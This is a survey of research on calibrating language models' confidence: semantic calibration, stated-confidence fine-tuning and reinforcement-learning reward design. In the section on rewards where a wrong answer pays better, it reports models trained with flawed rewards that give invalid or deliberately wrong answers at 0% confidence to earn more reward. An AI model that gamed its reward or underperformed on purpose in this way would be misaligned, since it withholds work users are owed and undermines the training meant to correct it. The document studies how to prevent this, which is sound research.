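On a multiple-choice question, one token can be the whole answer, so calibrated token probabilities are enough. When a model answers freely, it splits its probability among many wordings of the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore ask the model the same question 50 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" name Canberra, the semantic confidence is 70%.

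Base models are well calibrated in this sense, although nothing in pretraining refers to groups of answers. If a model's most common answer were right only 60% of the time whenever its semantic confidence was 70%, lowering the total probability of that answer to 60%, across all its wordings, would reduce the log loss by about 0.023 per question on average. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, which would explain the calibration.

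Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument, that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its loss. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of the model's top answer by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer. They assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, though Nakkiran had earlier helped to prove a related result for networks that reach the lowest loss possible for their size. Nakkiran and colleagues also have to explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied were so overconfident. They point to a difference in how developers train the models. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, because they care about accuracy, while developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before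 it rises.

How easily a model can learn an adjustment depends on how well it can predict its own answer. The model writes one token at a time, so it can change the total probability of answering "Canberra" only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Suppose it begins its answer with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "The" 40% and "Sydney" 10%, and half of the answers beginning with "The" name Canberra, for a total of 70%. To lower the total to 60% in the way the proof requires, the model has to begin with "Canberra" 43% of the time, "The" 44% and "Sydney" 13%, and name Canberra in only 39% of the answers that begin with "The".

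The right change to the probability of "The" depends on how often answers that begin with it end in Canberra, so the model needs a forecast of this before it writes them. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from such forecasts. Their proof shows that a model could represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn it.

The account therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict it for models that reason at length first, since they often can't predict their answer before reasoning, or for models whose later training used something other than log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a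 phrase or a full sentence, were well calibrated, small models about as well as large ones.

Many of the models with further training were overconfident. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the type of training matters. The first was a base model, the second was that model fine-tuned on example conversations, and the third was the fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the responses people prefer. The first two, trained only with log loss, were better calibrated than the third.

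Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, at least in mathematics. Base models became *under*confident, because the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often won by a small margin. To test whether calibration depended on a model foreseeing its own answers, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five base models to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted the spread well and high where it predicted badly, which was mainly when the models reasoned first.

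Calibration also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Log loss rewards matching that text, whether or not it is true, so a model can be perfectly calibrated to what people write and still be confident in a popular mistake. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions and found that agreement among sampled final answers was well calibrated even in reasoning models and instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions. The theory predicts when calibration should arise but doesn't rule out other ways it could, so this finding doesn't contradict it. The measures also differ. On multiple-choice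 questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, which can be high even when confidence is consistently too low.

### What pretraining leaves uncalibrated

None of this evidence from pretraining concerns stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The base models' token probabilities for the options had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 to 0.10. Instruction tuning raised the ECE by 0.13 on average, and the standard chat format added nearly 0.03 more.

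But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same base models to state a percentage for each option, ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52. Instruction tuning increased this error too, but it can't have been the original cause, because the base models were already poorly calibrated. More likely, pretraining rewards a model for predicting the confidence statements people write, which describe what people know. A model has different strengths and weaknesses, so it needs examples based on its own performance.

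### Labels from a model's own record

No data set lists how likely a particular model is to be right about a particular question, so Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) constructed their own labels in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and wrote 21 arithmetic tasks called CalibratedMath. They divided each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers were written. GPT-3 was far worse than people at some of this arithmetic, so it couldn't become well calibrated by copying human confidence.

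Training used only tasks related to addition and subtraction, including rounding and continuing a sequence. For each sub-task, GPT-3 answered 100 questions, and its accuracy became the confidence label for all 100. If it got 61 right, every training example from that sub-task consisted of a question, GPT-3's answer, whether right or wrong, and the label "61%". This produced about 10,000 examples. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's original answers throughout, so they trained and tested only the confidence that followed each answer.

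Such labels are calibrated by construction but crude, because they give an easy question in a hard sub-task the same confidence as the other questions. Suppose GPT-3 gets one of two questions right, and already has 100% confidence in the right answer and 0% in the wrong one. Its squared error is zero, but fitting it to the shared label of 50% would raise the error to 0.25. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this. After about 2,700 examples, the model was still getting closer to the labels, but its squared error on individual training questions had stopped falling, so they stopped training there.

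They then tested the model on two kinds of question that weren't in its training data. Multi-answer questions have several right answers, as in "Name any prime number below 208". These were much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%, so good calibration required higher confidence. Multiply-divide questions were somewhat harder than the training questions.

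The table compares the trained model's stated confidence with three alternatives. The first is the token probability of GPT-3's answer, without further training. The second comes from fine-tuning GPT-3 to write "True" or "False" after its answer, a trained version of P(True). The third is the constant confidence that would have scored best on the training questions. Squared error is the Brier score multiplied by 100. Calibration error is similar to ECE but uses groups of equal size.

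| Confidence | Multi-answer: squared error | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: squared error | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Token probability | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| "True" or "False", after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 38.4 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Constant | 34.1 | 31.1 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

On the multi-answer questions, stated confidence was clearly the best calibrated, although it was still too low. Part of its advantage over token probability comes from the questions having several right answers. A model that can name many primes below 208 spreads its probability among them, so each correct answer gets a low token probability.

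On multiplication and division, GPT-3's stated confidence was no better than a constant guess by squared error and much worse by calibration error, while both token-based methods did well. A constant guess was hard to beat on calibration because GPT-3's average accuracy was close to its accuracy in training, but the token-based results show that better information about individual answers was available.

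The form of the labels also mattered. When Lin and colleagues replaced percentages with five confidence categories, squared error rose from 22.0 to 29.0 on the multi-answer questions but fell from 15.5 to 12.7 on multiplication and division. They named the categories "john", "sam" and three other arbitrary names, which worked very slightly better than words like "low" and "high". Training on multiplication and division instead, with percentages as labels, gave a squared error of 36.3 on the multi-answer questions, not far below the 40.1 from always giving the same confidence. GPT-3 had rarely been right more than half the time on the new training tasks, so few labels were above 50%, and the model seems to have written only numbers it had seen in training.

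The model wasn't simply copying its token probabilities, since its stated confidence and those probabilities did well on different questions. It might instead have learned cues about difficulty, such as that long numbers are hard. To check, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the five-category version of GPT-3 clearly beat this model, scoring 12.7 against 17.7 (lower is better). On the multi-answer questions it was barely ahead, at 29.0 against 29.7, so cues about difficulty could account for much of the result there.

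Other evidence suggests that GPT-3 already had useful information about its answers before fine-tuning. With 50 labeled examples in the prompt and no change to its weights, its confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning, at least when the researchers averaged over its five most likely confidence values. Fifty examples cover only a small part of the range of tasks and difficulties, so the model probably wasn't learning to judge them from scratch. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the model was expressing uncertainty it already had, but they note that a model can in principle be calibrated by imitation alone.

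Newer models can also learn from their own record. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before fine-tuning and 0.73 after models were fine-tuned to predict their own accuracy. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because confidence was measured differently each time. The first figure used the confidence the models stated in writing, and the second used a small component that read their internal states.

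### Copying an external map into the weights

Confidence labels can be more precise if they vary by question. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences* (2024), a workshop paper with preliminary results, proposed getting these labels from an external map. Hager, Mueller and colleagues fully developed this hybrid method in *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025).

The researchers start with questions the model didn't see in training and have it answer each one 100 times. As in semantic calibration, they count how often each distinct answer appears. They then fit an isotonic regression that converts this frequency into the chance that the answer is right. Suppose an answer appears in 90 of the 100 samples, and answers that frequent are right 70% of the time. The researchers translate 70% into "high confidence", their phrase for 60% to 80%, and write a training example that pairs the answer with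 that phrase. After fine-tuning on many such examples, the model gives an answer and a confidence phrase in a single response, so users don't need the 100 samples or the regression.

Hager and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on MMLU and on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. After training, the models had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.78, higher than any of the alternatives for each model on each dataset. Asking the models for a confidence phrase without this training gave 0.54 to 0.59, and a method that draws 20 samples for every new question gave 0.60 to 0.67. In the best case, the 3-billion-parameter model on SocialIQA, 83% of the answers with high or very high confidence were right, compared with 65% of all its answers.

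The map contributed a good deal to that result. The same training with unmapped frequencies gave an AUROC of 0.68 instead of 0.78. A non-decreasing map can't reorder answers, so the gain probably comes from having only five phrases. If an overconfident model gives most of its answers a frequency above 80%, those answers all get the label "very high confidence" without the map, whereas the map spreads them over several phrases. For two smaller models whose frequencies were already well calibrated, the map made almost no difference.

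All four models fine-tuned with this recipe were 1 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals when prompted for an answer and a confidence phrase. One cause may be the wrong answers in the training data. A model needs some of these to learn when to write "low confidence", but they also train it to give wrong answers. In a smaller model, raising the limit on wrong examples from zero to three per question increased AUROC from 0.72 to 0.76 but reduced accuracy from 53% to 45%.

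The questions used to fit the map also have to be new to the model, because its accuracy on questions it has trained on is a poor guide to its accuracy on others. When Hager and colleagues tried the recipe on a model that had already trained on the questions, AUROC was 0.873, slightly below the 0.892 they got by fitting a map to the model's token probabilities. The recipe gave better results without the map. Hager and colleagues didn't test whether the trained confidence carries over to new tasks, but Steyvers and colleagues (2025) did, using a similar recipe.

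The distinction between external and trained-in calibration is small in this recipe, because an analyst estimates the number behind each phrase from a fitted curve, and training then makes the model produce that estimate.

### Training without confidence labels

Lin and colleagues considered their own labels a compromise. They thought it would be more principled to use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, and to set the rewards with a proper scoring rule. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a proper scoring rule in ordinary fine-tuning. The only feedback it requires is whether each answer was right.

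The obstacle is that a model states its confidence by writing a token, such as "80", and one can't make small adjustments to a token. One can, however, adjust the probabilities with which the model chooses among the possible tokens. ConfTuner lets the model answer, reads off the probability *q*ᵢ of each confidence token, and works out the average Brier score the model would get if it picked a token at random with those probabilities. If token *i* stands for confidence *c*ᵢ, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this tokenized Brier score is

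$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_i q_i\,(y - c_i)^2.$$

Suppose the answer has probability *p* of being right. The expected Brier score for reporting *c*ᵢ is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c*ᵢ − *p*)², as before, so the expected loss is

$$p(1-p) + \sum_i q_i\,(c_i - p)^2.$$

The model can't change the first part. The second part is a weighted average of squared distances from *p*, which is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest distance. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the token closest to the true chance of being right.

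Take a model with only three confidence tokens and an answer that is right 70% of the time.

| Token | Cost if right | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

A model that chooses these tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.07 + 0.075 + 0.18, or 0.325. Always writing "50%" lowers the loss to 0.25. Choosing "50%" with probability 0.6 and "100%" with probability 0.4 would make the *average* report 70%, but the loss would be 0.27. It is sensible for the score to penalize this spread, because a user sees only one token.

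The proof is about expected loss, but on any single training example the loss is lowest at 100% if the answer is right and at 0% if it is wrong. A model that memorized its training examples would learn to write only those two numbers. A model learns to write 70% only if it treats many similar answers alike and 70% of them are right. Li and colleagues trained for only two or three passes through the data and found that 2,000 examples were enough.

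Their examples came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts from Wikipedia. They trained three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and on four data sets not used in training. Those four cover trivia, school mathematics, common misconceptions and yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The table shows each measure before and after training, with results averaged across the four unseen data sets.

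| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unseen data sets | AUROC, unseen data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

All three models improved on average across the unseen data sets, in both discrimination and calibration. But substantial errors remained, and some results hardly changed. For example, Qwen's ECE on mathematics was 0.131 before training and 0.130 after. Qwen was also off by 42 percentage points on the kind of question it had trained on, so training can leave a model far from the optimum that the proof describes.

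The training data also affected calibration. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE was 0.23 on HotpotQA and fell from 0.13 to 0.08 on mathematics.

Accuracy sometimes fell, as it did with the hybrid recipe. On the yes-or-no questions, Llama's accuracy dropped from 71% to 67% and Ministral's from 68% to 62%, though Ministral's rose from 38% to 43% on the questions about misconceptions. Llama also needed an extra loss term to keep it close to the original model, because without one it sometimes left out the confidence or repeated itself.

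Some of what ConfTuner achieves may be available without training. Across all five data sets, the trained Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.674, but P(True) from the untrained model already had 0.669. The trained model's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.11 against 0.34 for P(True). Training may mostly have raised the discrimination of stated confidence to the level P(True) already had, and put it on a better scale.

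An external map can also correct a confidence scale, but Li and colleagues didn't fit one for comparison. They write that existing calibration methods can't be applied directly to stated confidence, but Shen has since fitted maps to stated confidences without difficulty, as have Luo and colleagues. So the results don't show that ConfTuner calibrates better than a map would. The gain in AUROC over the original stated confidence is stronger evidence for training, because temperature or Platt scaling could not have produced it.

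Li and colleagues compared ConfTuner with a separate confidence predictor, a single trained layer that reads Llama's final internal state and leaves the model unchanged. The better of two versions of the predictor came close to ConfTuner, with an AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.13. ConfTuner's loss can also train one model to judge another. Llama learned to rate answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o with an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, so the method doesn't depend on a model having special access to its own uncertainty.

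ConfTuner needs a fixed list of confidence tokens in a known place after the answer, whereas reinforcement learning can score whatever the model writes. Untrained models tend to state only a few different confidence levels, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes CalibSFT, which uses fine-tuning on examples to change this pattern before reinforcement learning begins.

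## How can rewards teach a model to report its confidence?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Developers use it to improve reasoning, usually by rewarding only correctness, which tends to leave models overconfident. They can add a reward for accurate confidence, but a badly designed one lets a model earn a higher reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

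### Why rewarding only correct answers encourages confident guessing

The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "I don't know" also earns 0, so an unsure model can only gain by guessing. The reward also does not depend on the confidence the model reports, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, so the model loses nothing by sounding certain.

The reward also makes token probabilities more extreme. Take a group of similar questions on which a model's favorite answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30% of the time. If the model gives its favorite with probability *q*, its expected reward is

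$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest when *q* is 1. Log loss, by contrast, is lowest when *q* is 0.7. Always giving the favorite is the right policy for accuracy, but *q* then says nothing about how likely the answer is to be right.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue more generally that this reward drives a model to put all its probability on one correct response. The model could earn just as much by spreading the probability over several correct responses, so the reward doesn't require this collapse. In practice, probabilities do become more extreme. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. The model's average confidence, measured by token probability,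 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO also narrowed the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong responses.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared training methods by training copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on the same data, which covered seven sets of questions. They measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen label or, when the model answered freely, as a version of P(True).

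| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Direct preference optimization | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

In this table, ECE fell slightly after GRPO and AUROC barely changed, although Xie and colleagues describe GRPO as degrading the model's confidence. They attribute the lower ECE to accuracy rising toward the model's confidence, which was still too high. The starting model had already been trained with GRPO, so the experiment shows that more GRPO doesn't repair calibration, while fine-tuning with log loss does. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern.

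Confidence that is nearly always very high or very low is also awkward to use. Xie and colleagues had models look up documents whenever their confidence on a trivia question fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that led to a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the original model, because its confidence rarely fell between those values. For the model fine-tuned on examples, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a user could control how often it looked things up.

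### A reward for being right and knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence after its answer and subtract the squared error of that confidence from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the reported confidence, the reward is

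$$R = y - (r-y)^2.$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² and a wrong one earns −*r*². For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-r)^2\bigr] - (1-p)r^2 = p^2 - (r-p)^2.$$

Whatever answer the model gives, it gets the highest average reward by reporting a confidence *r* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. That average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. Damani and colleagues prove both properties in a theorem.

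Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a result that helps to explain why it works. They show that rewards with these properties amount to a series of exams with different penalties for wrong answers, built on a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. In RLCR's case, one can picture a long row of small bets on the answer. The bet at threshold *t* wins an amount proportional to 1 − *t* if the answer is right and loses an amount proportional to *t* if it is wrong, so it breaks even when the answer has probability *t* of being right. Reporting 70% means accepting every bet with a threshold below 70%. An honest report accepts exactly the profitable bets, and a better answer makes more of them profitable:

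$$\int_0^p 2\bigl[p(1-t)-(1-p)t\bigr]\,dt = \int_0^p 2(p-t)\,dt = p^2.$$

The theorem describes the best policy, but training might not reach it. The reward may provide little incentive to improve on hard questions. At confidence *r*, a right answer earns only 2*r* more than a wrong one, so at 5% confidence the difference is 0.1, compared with 1 under the standard reward.

### When a wrong answer pays better

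Rewarding only calibration, using a proper scoring rule on its own, can favor deliberately wrong answers. Proper scoring rules are designed for forecasters who can't choose the event they predict, but a language model chooses its own answer. With the squared-error term alone, an answer that has an even chance of being right scores −0.25 on average when the model honestly reports 50% confidence. An absurd answer given at 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible score.

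Adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer fixes this for squared error but not for the logarithmic score, which is the negative of the log loss. The table shows the expected reward for honest reports under several designs.

| Reward | Surely wrong, 0% | 25% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
| Log score only | 0 | −0.56 | −0.69 | −0.33 |
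| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correctness and log score | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

With correctness plus the log score, an honest report earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). As *p* increases, this changes at the rate

$$1 + \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is negative until *p* reaches about 27%. Over that range, a better answer earns less. The total doesn't climb back above zero until *p* is about 65%, so on any question where its best answer has a smaller chance than that, the model earns more by being wrong on purpose. A larger correctness bonus shrinks the problem but can't remove it, because the logarithm has no lower limit as *p* approaches zero. For the squared error the corresponding rate is 2*p*, which is never negative. A bonus of 1 is just large enough, and doubling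 the squared error already makes deliberate mistakes profitable below 50%.

Rewarding a model for correctness plus the log score can teach it to give invalid answers at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which one of five options comes up at random with unknown probabilities. The model sees up to five earlier draws before predicting the next, and it may also give an invalid answer at 0% confidence. When trained with this reward, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both zero. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

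Tan and colleagues found the same behavior on ordinary question sets. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards and tested it on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source passages per question, sometimes including passages needed for the answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on this version.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
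| Squared error only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and 0.19 × log score | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Doubling the squared error reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on questions it was unlikely to get right. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" at 0% confidence. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both flawed combinations reduced accuracy to almost zero. On the original HotpotQA, however, adding the full log score lowered accuracy by only one point, and Damani and colleagues saw no collapse there either. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether a model learns to give up in this way.

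As the last row of the table shows, multiplying the log score by 0.19, or 1/ln 202, removes the model's incentive to make deliberate mistakes when its chance of being right is above 1/203, or about 0.5%. A developer can rule out the remaining cases by not allowing confidence reports below that level.

Tan and colleagues also derive a general test for a safe reward. Let *f*(*r*) be the reward for a right answer at confidence *r*, and *g*(*r*) the reward for a wrong one. The test requires that

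$$\frac{f'(r)}{1-r} = -\frac{g'(r)}{r} \ge 0,$$

and that a right answer earn at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. The equation makes honest reports optimal, and the condition near zero ensures that better answers never earn less. For RLCR, both sides of the equation equal 2. The standard correctness reward also passes, with both sides equal to zero, but only because every report earns the same. Strict honesty requires them to be positive.

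Many rewards pass this stricter test, but they differ in which errors they penalize most. Under RLCR, a report 20 points too high lowers the expected reward by 0.04, the same as one 20 points too low. Another safe reward gives *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 90% lowers this expected reward by about 0.13, while reporting 50% lowers it by only about 0.05. As expected, models in the experiments generally became less overconfident as the penalty for overconfidence increased. But a safe reward doesn't guarantee good training. Accuracy on the easier problems in the difficult mathematics set was 33% with this second reward, compared with 51% for RLCR and 53% for correctness alone.

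### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

A model can't increase its reward through deliberate mistakes if training never changes how it answers. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model first answers a question. The researchers then treat that answer as fixed, have the model rate its confidence from 0 to 10, and use the log score to reward only the rating. They keep ratings slightly away from 0% and 100% when computing the score, because a wrong answer at 100% would otherwise receive an infinite penalty.

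The log score discourages unjustified certainty more strongly than the squared error does, because it penalizes extreme errors more. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the squared error from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty from 2.3 to 4.6.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On new questions from the same set, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The model mostly gave confidence ratings of 8 or above before training, but used much more of the scale afterwards.

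Rescaling alone could not have raised AUROC this much, so the model learned to use information missing from its original ratings. A separate confidence predictor that used the model's internal states had slightly better calibration, with an ECE of 0.019, but a lower AUROC of 0.817. Four other models of 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved, though less evenly. Qwen2.5 3B reached an AUROC of 0.907, but its ECE fell only from 0.533 to 0.148. For all four models, the separate predictor had a lower ECE than the trained model.

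The researchers then tested the trivia-trained Llama on two kinds of questions it hadn't trained on: medical exam questions from MedQA and everyday reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

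Discrimination improved on both MedQA and CommonsenseQA, but far less than on trivia. Calibration improved only on MedQA. In response to the CommonsenseQA result, Bani-Harouni and colleagues correctly note that ECE ignores discrimination, but an average gap of 29 percentage points would still mislead anyone who took the confidence ratings literally.

The method also improved calibration when questions had several right answers and the model rated its confidence in each one, reducing ECE from 0.532 to 0.082. A model trained only on single answers to such questions had an ECE of 0.178 on the full lists of answers.

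### When one reward has to teach two skills

Fixing the answers protects accuracy but prevents the model from learning to reason better at the same time. RLCR trains reasoning and confidence reporting together, but its single reward can credit one for the other because GRPO ordinarily applies the same adjustment to every token in a response. Suppose a model answers a question four times and is always wrong, three times at 90% confidence and once at 10%. RLCR gives the confident responses −0.81 each and the doubtful one −0.01, for a group average of −0.61. The doubtful response is 0.60 above average, so training reinforces all of it, including the faulty reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Under the standard reward, all four would earn 0 and training would change nothing.

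Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration whenever a model is overconfident. Correct responses tend to carry higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, while calibration requires average confidence to fall. They prove that the two updates point in opposing directions in this case.

However, their proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although the accuracy update changes it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 90% confidence, and incorrectly half the time, with 70% confidence. Its average confidence is 80%, 30 points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% and the confidence levels for right and wrong answers stay the same, average confidence rises to 82%, but the gap shrinks to 22 points. The proof therefore explains why separate updates can interfere,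 but not why better accuracy should make calibration worse overall. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best final policy, not how training reaches it.

Ma and colleagues' own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), puts a marker between the answer and the confidence and trains the two parts separately. The reasoning and answer receive only the correctness reward. The confidence is rewarded for being close to a target that mixes the response's own result with the accuracy of the whole group of responses to the same question. If two of eight responses are right and the two components are weighted equally, the target is 62.5% for the right responses and 12.5% for the wrong ones. Including the group's accuracy makes the target more stable, because a single result is a noisy measure of how hard a question is.

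Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Without the separate updates, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. In the same experiments, RLCR had an accuracy of 56.5%, against 60.4% for the standard reward. But the model trained with the standard reward also dropped to 57.4% when it had to state its confidence, so much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from asking for a confidence at all. In Damani and colleagues' own tests, RLCR lowered accuracy by a point or less on the kind of question used for training.

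DCPO has a theoretical weakness because its confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note. It penalizes the absolute distance from the target instead of the squared distance. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the targets are 85% for right responses and 35% for wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% but 0.15 for reporting 85%, so the reward favors overstatement. Ma and colleagues' proof that separate training leads to calibrated confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used. Using the squared distance would remove the problem, since the best report would then be the average target, 70%.

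### Getting a model to try more than a few numbers

A reward can teach a model to write "40%" only if the model sometimes writes it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models gave less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems, even though many of their answers were wrong. During RLCR training of one of these models, Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly changed how often it gave each of a few confidence values it used often, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

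The researchers trace this to how training updates a choice. If the model writes confidence value *i* with probability πᵢ, and that value would earn *u*ᵢ on average, the push toward it is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where *ū* is the average reward over all the values the model writes. A rare value gets only a small push, however good it is. Take an answer with an even chance of being right and a model that can write only "95%" or "50%". Under the squared-error term, "50%" earns about 0.2 more. If the model writes it 1% of the time, the push toward it is 0.002. If the model writes it half the time, the push is 0.05, or 25 times as large. With eight responses per question, a value that the model writes 1% of the time doesn't appear at all in 92% of groups.

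CalibSFT is a fine-tuning step that the researchers add before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence label halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 15 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 65% and the wrong ones 15%. These labels average 30%, the same as the success rate, but they also teach the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Because 61% of the labels are exactly 0% or 100%, the researchers select equal numbers of examples for each label.

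This selection changes the mix of responses, so the labels are no longer strictly guaranteed to average to the success rate. In practice, calibration remained about as good. The model learns confidence from every response but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. This avoids a problem with Hager and colleagues' method, in which examples meant to teach low confidence also taught wrong answers.

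The researchers added this step to five reinforcement learning methods, including RLCR, DCPO and Rewarding Doubt, and tested each on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other problems. On average, ECE fell and AUROC rose for every method on both groups, and accuracy rose by more than a point. The table gives the averages for RLCR.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
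|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
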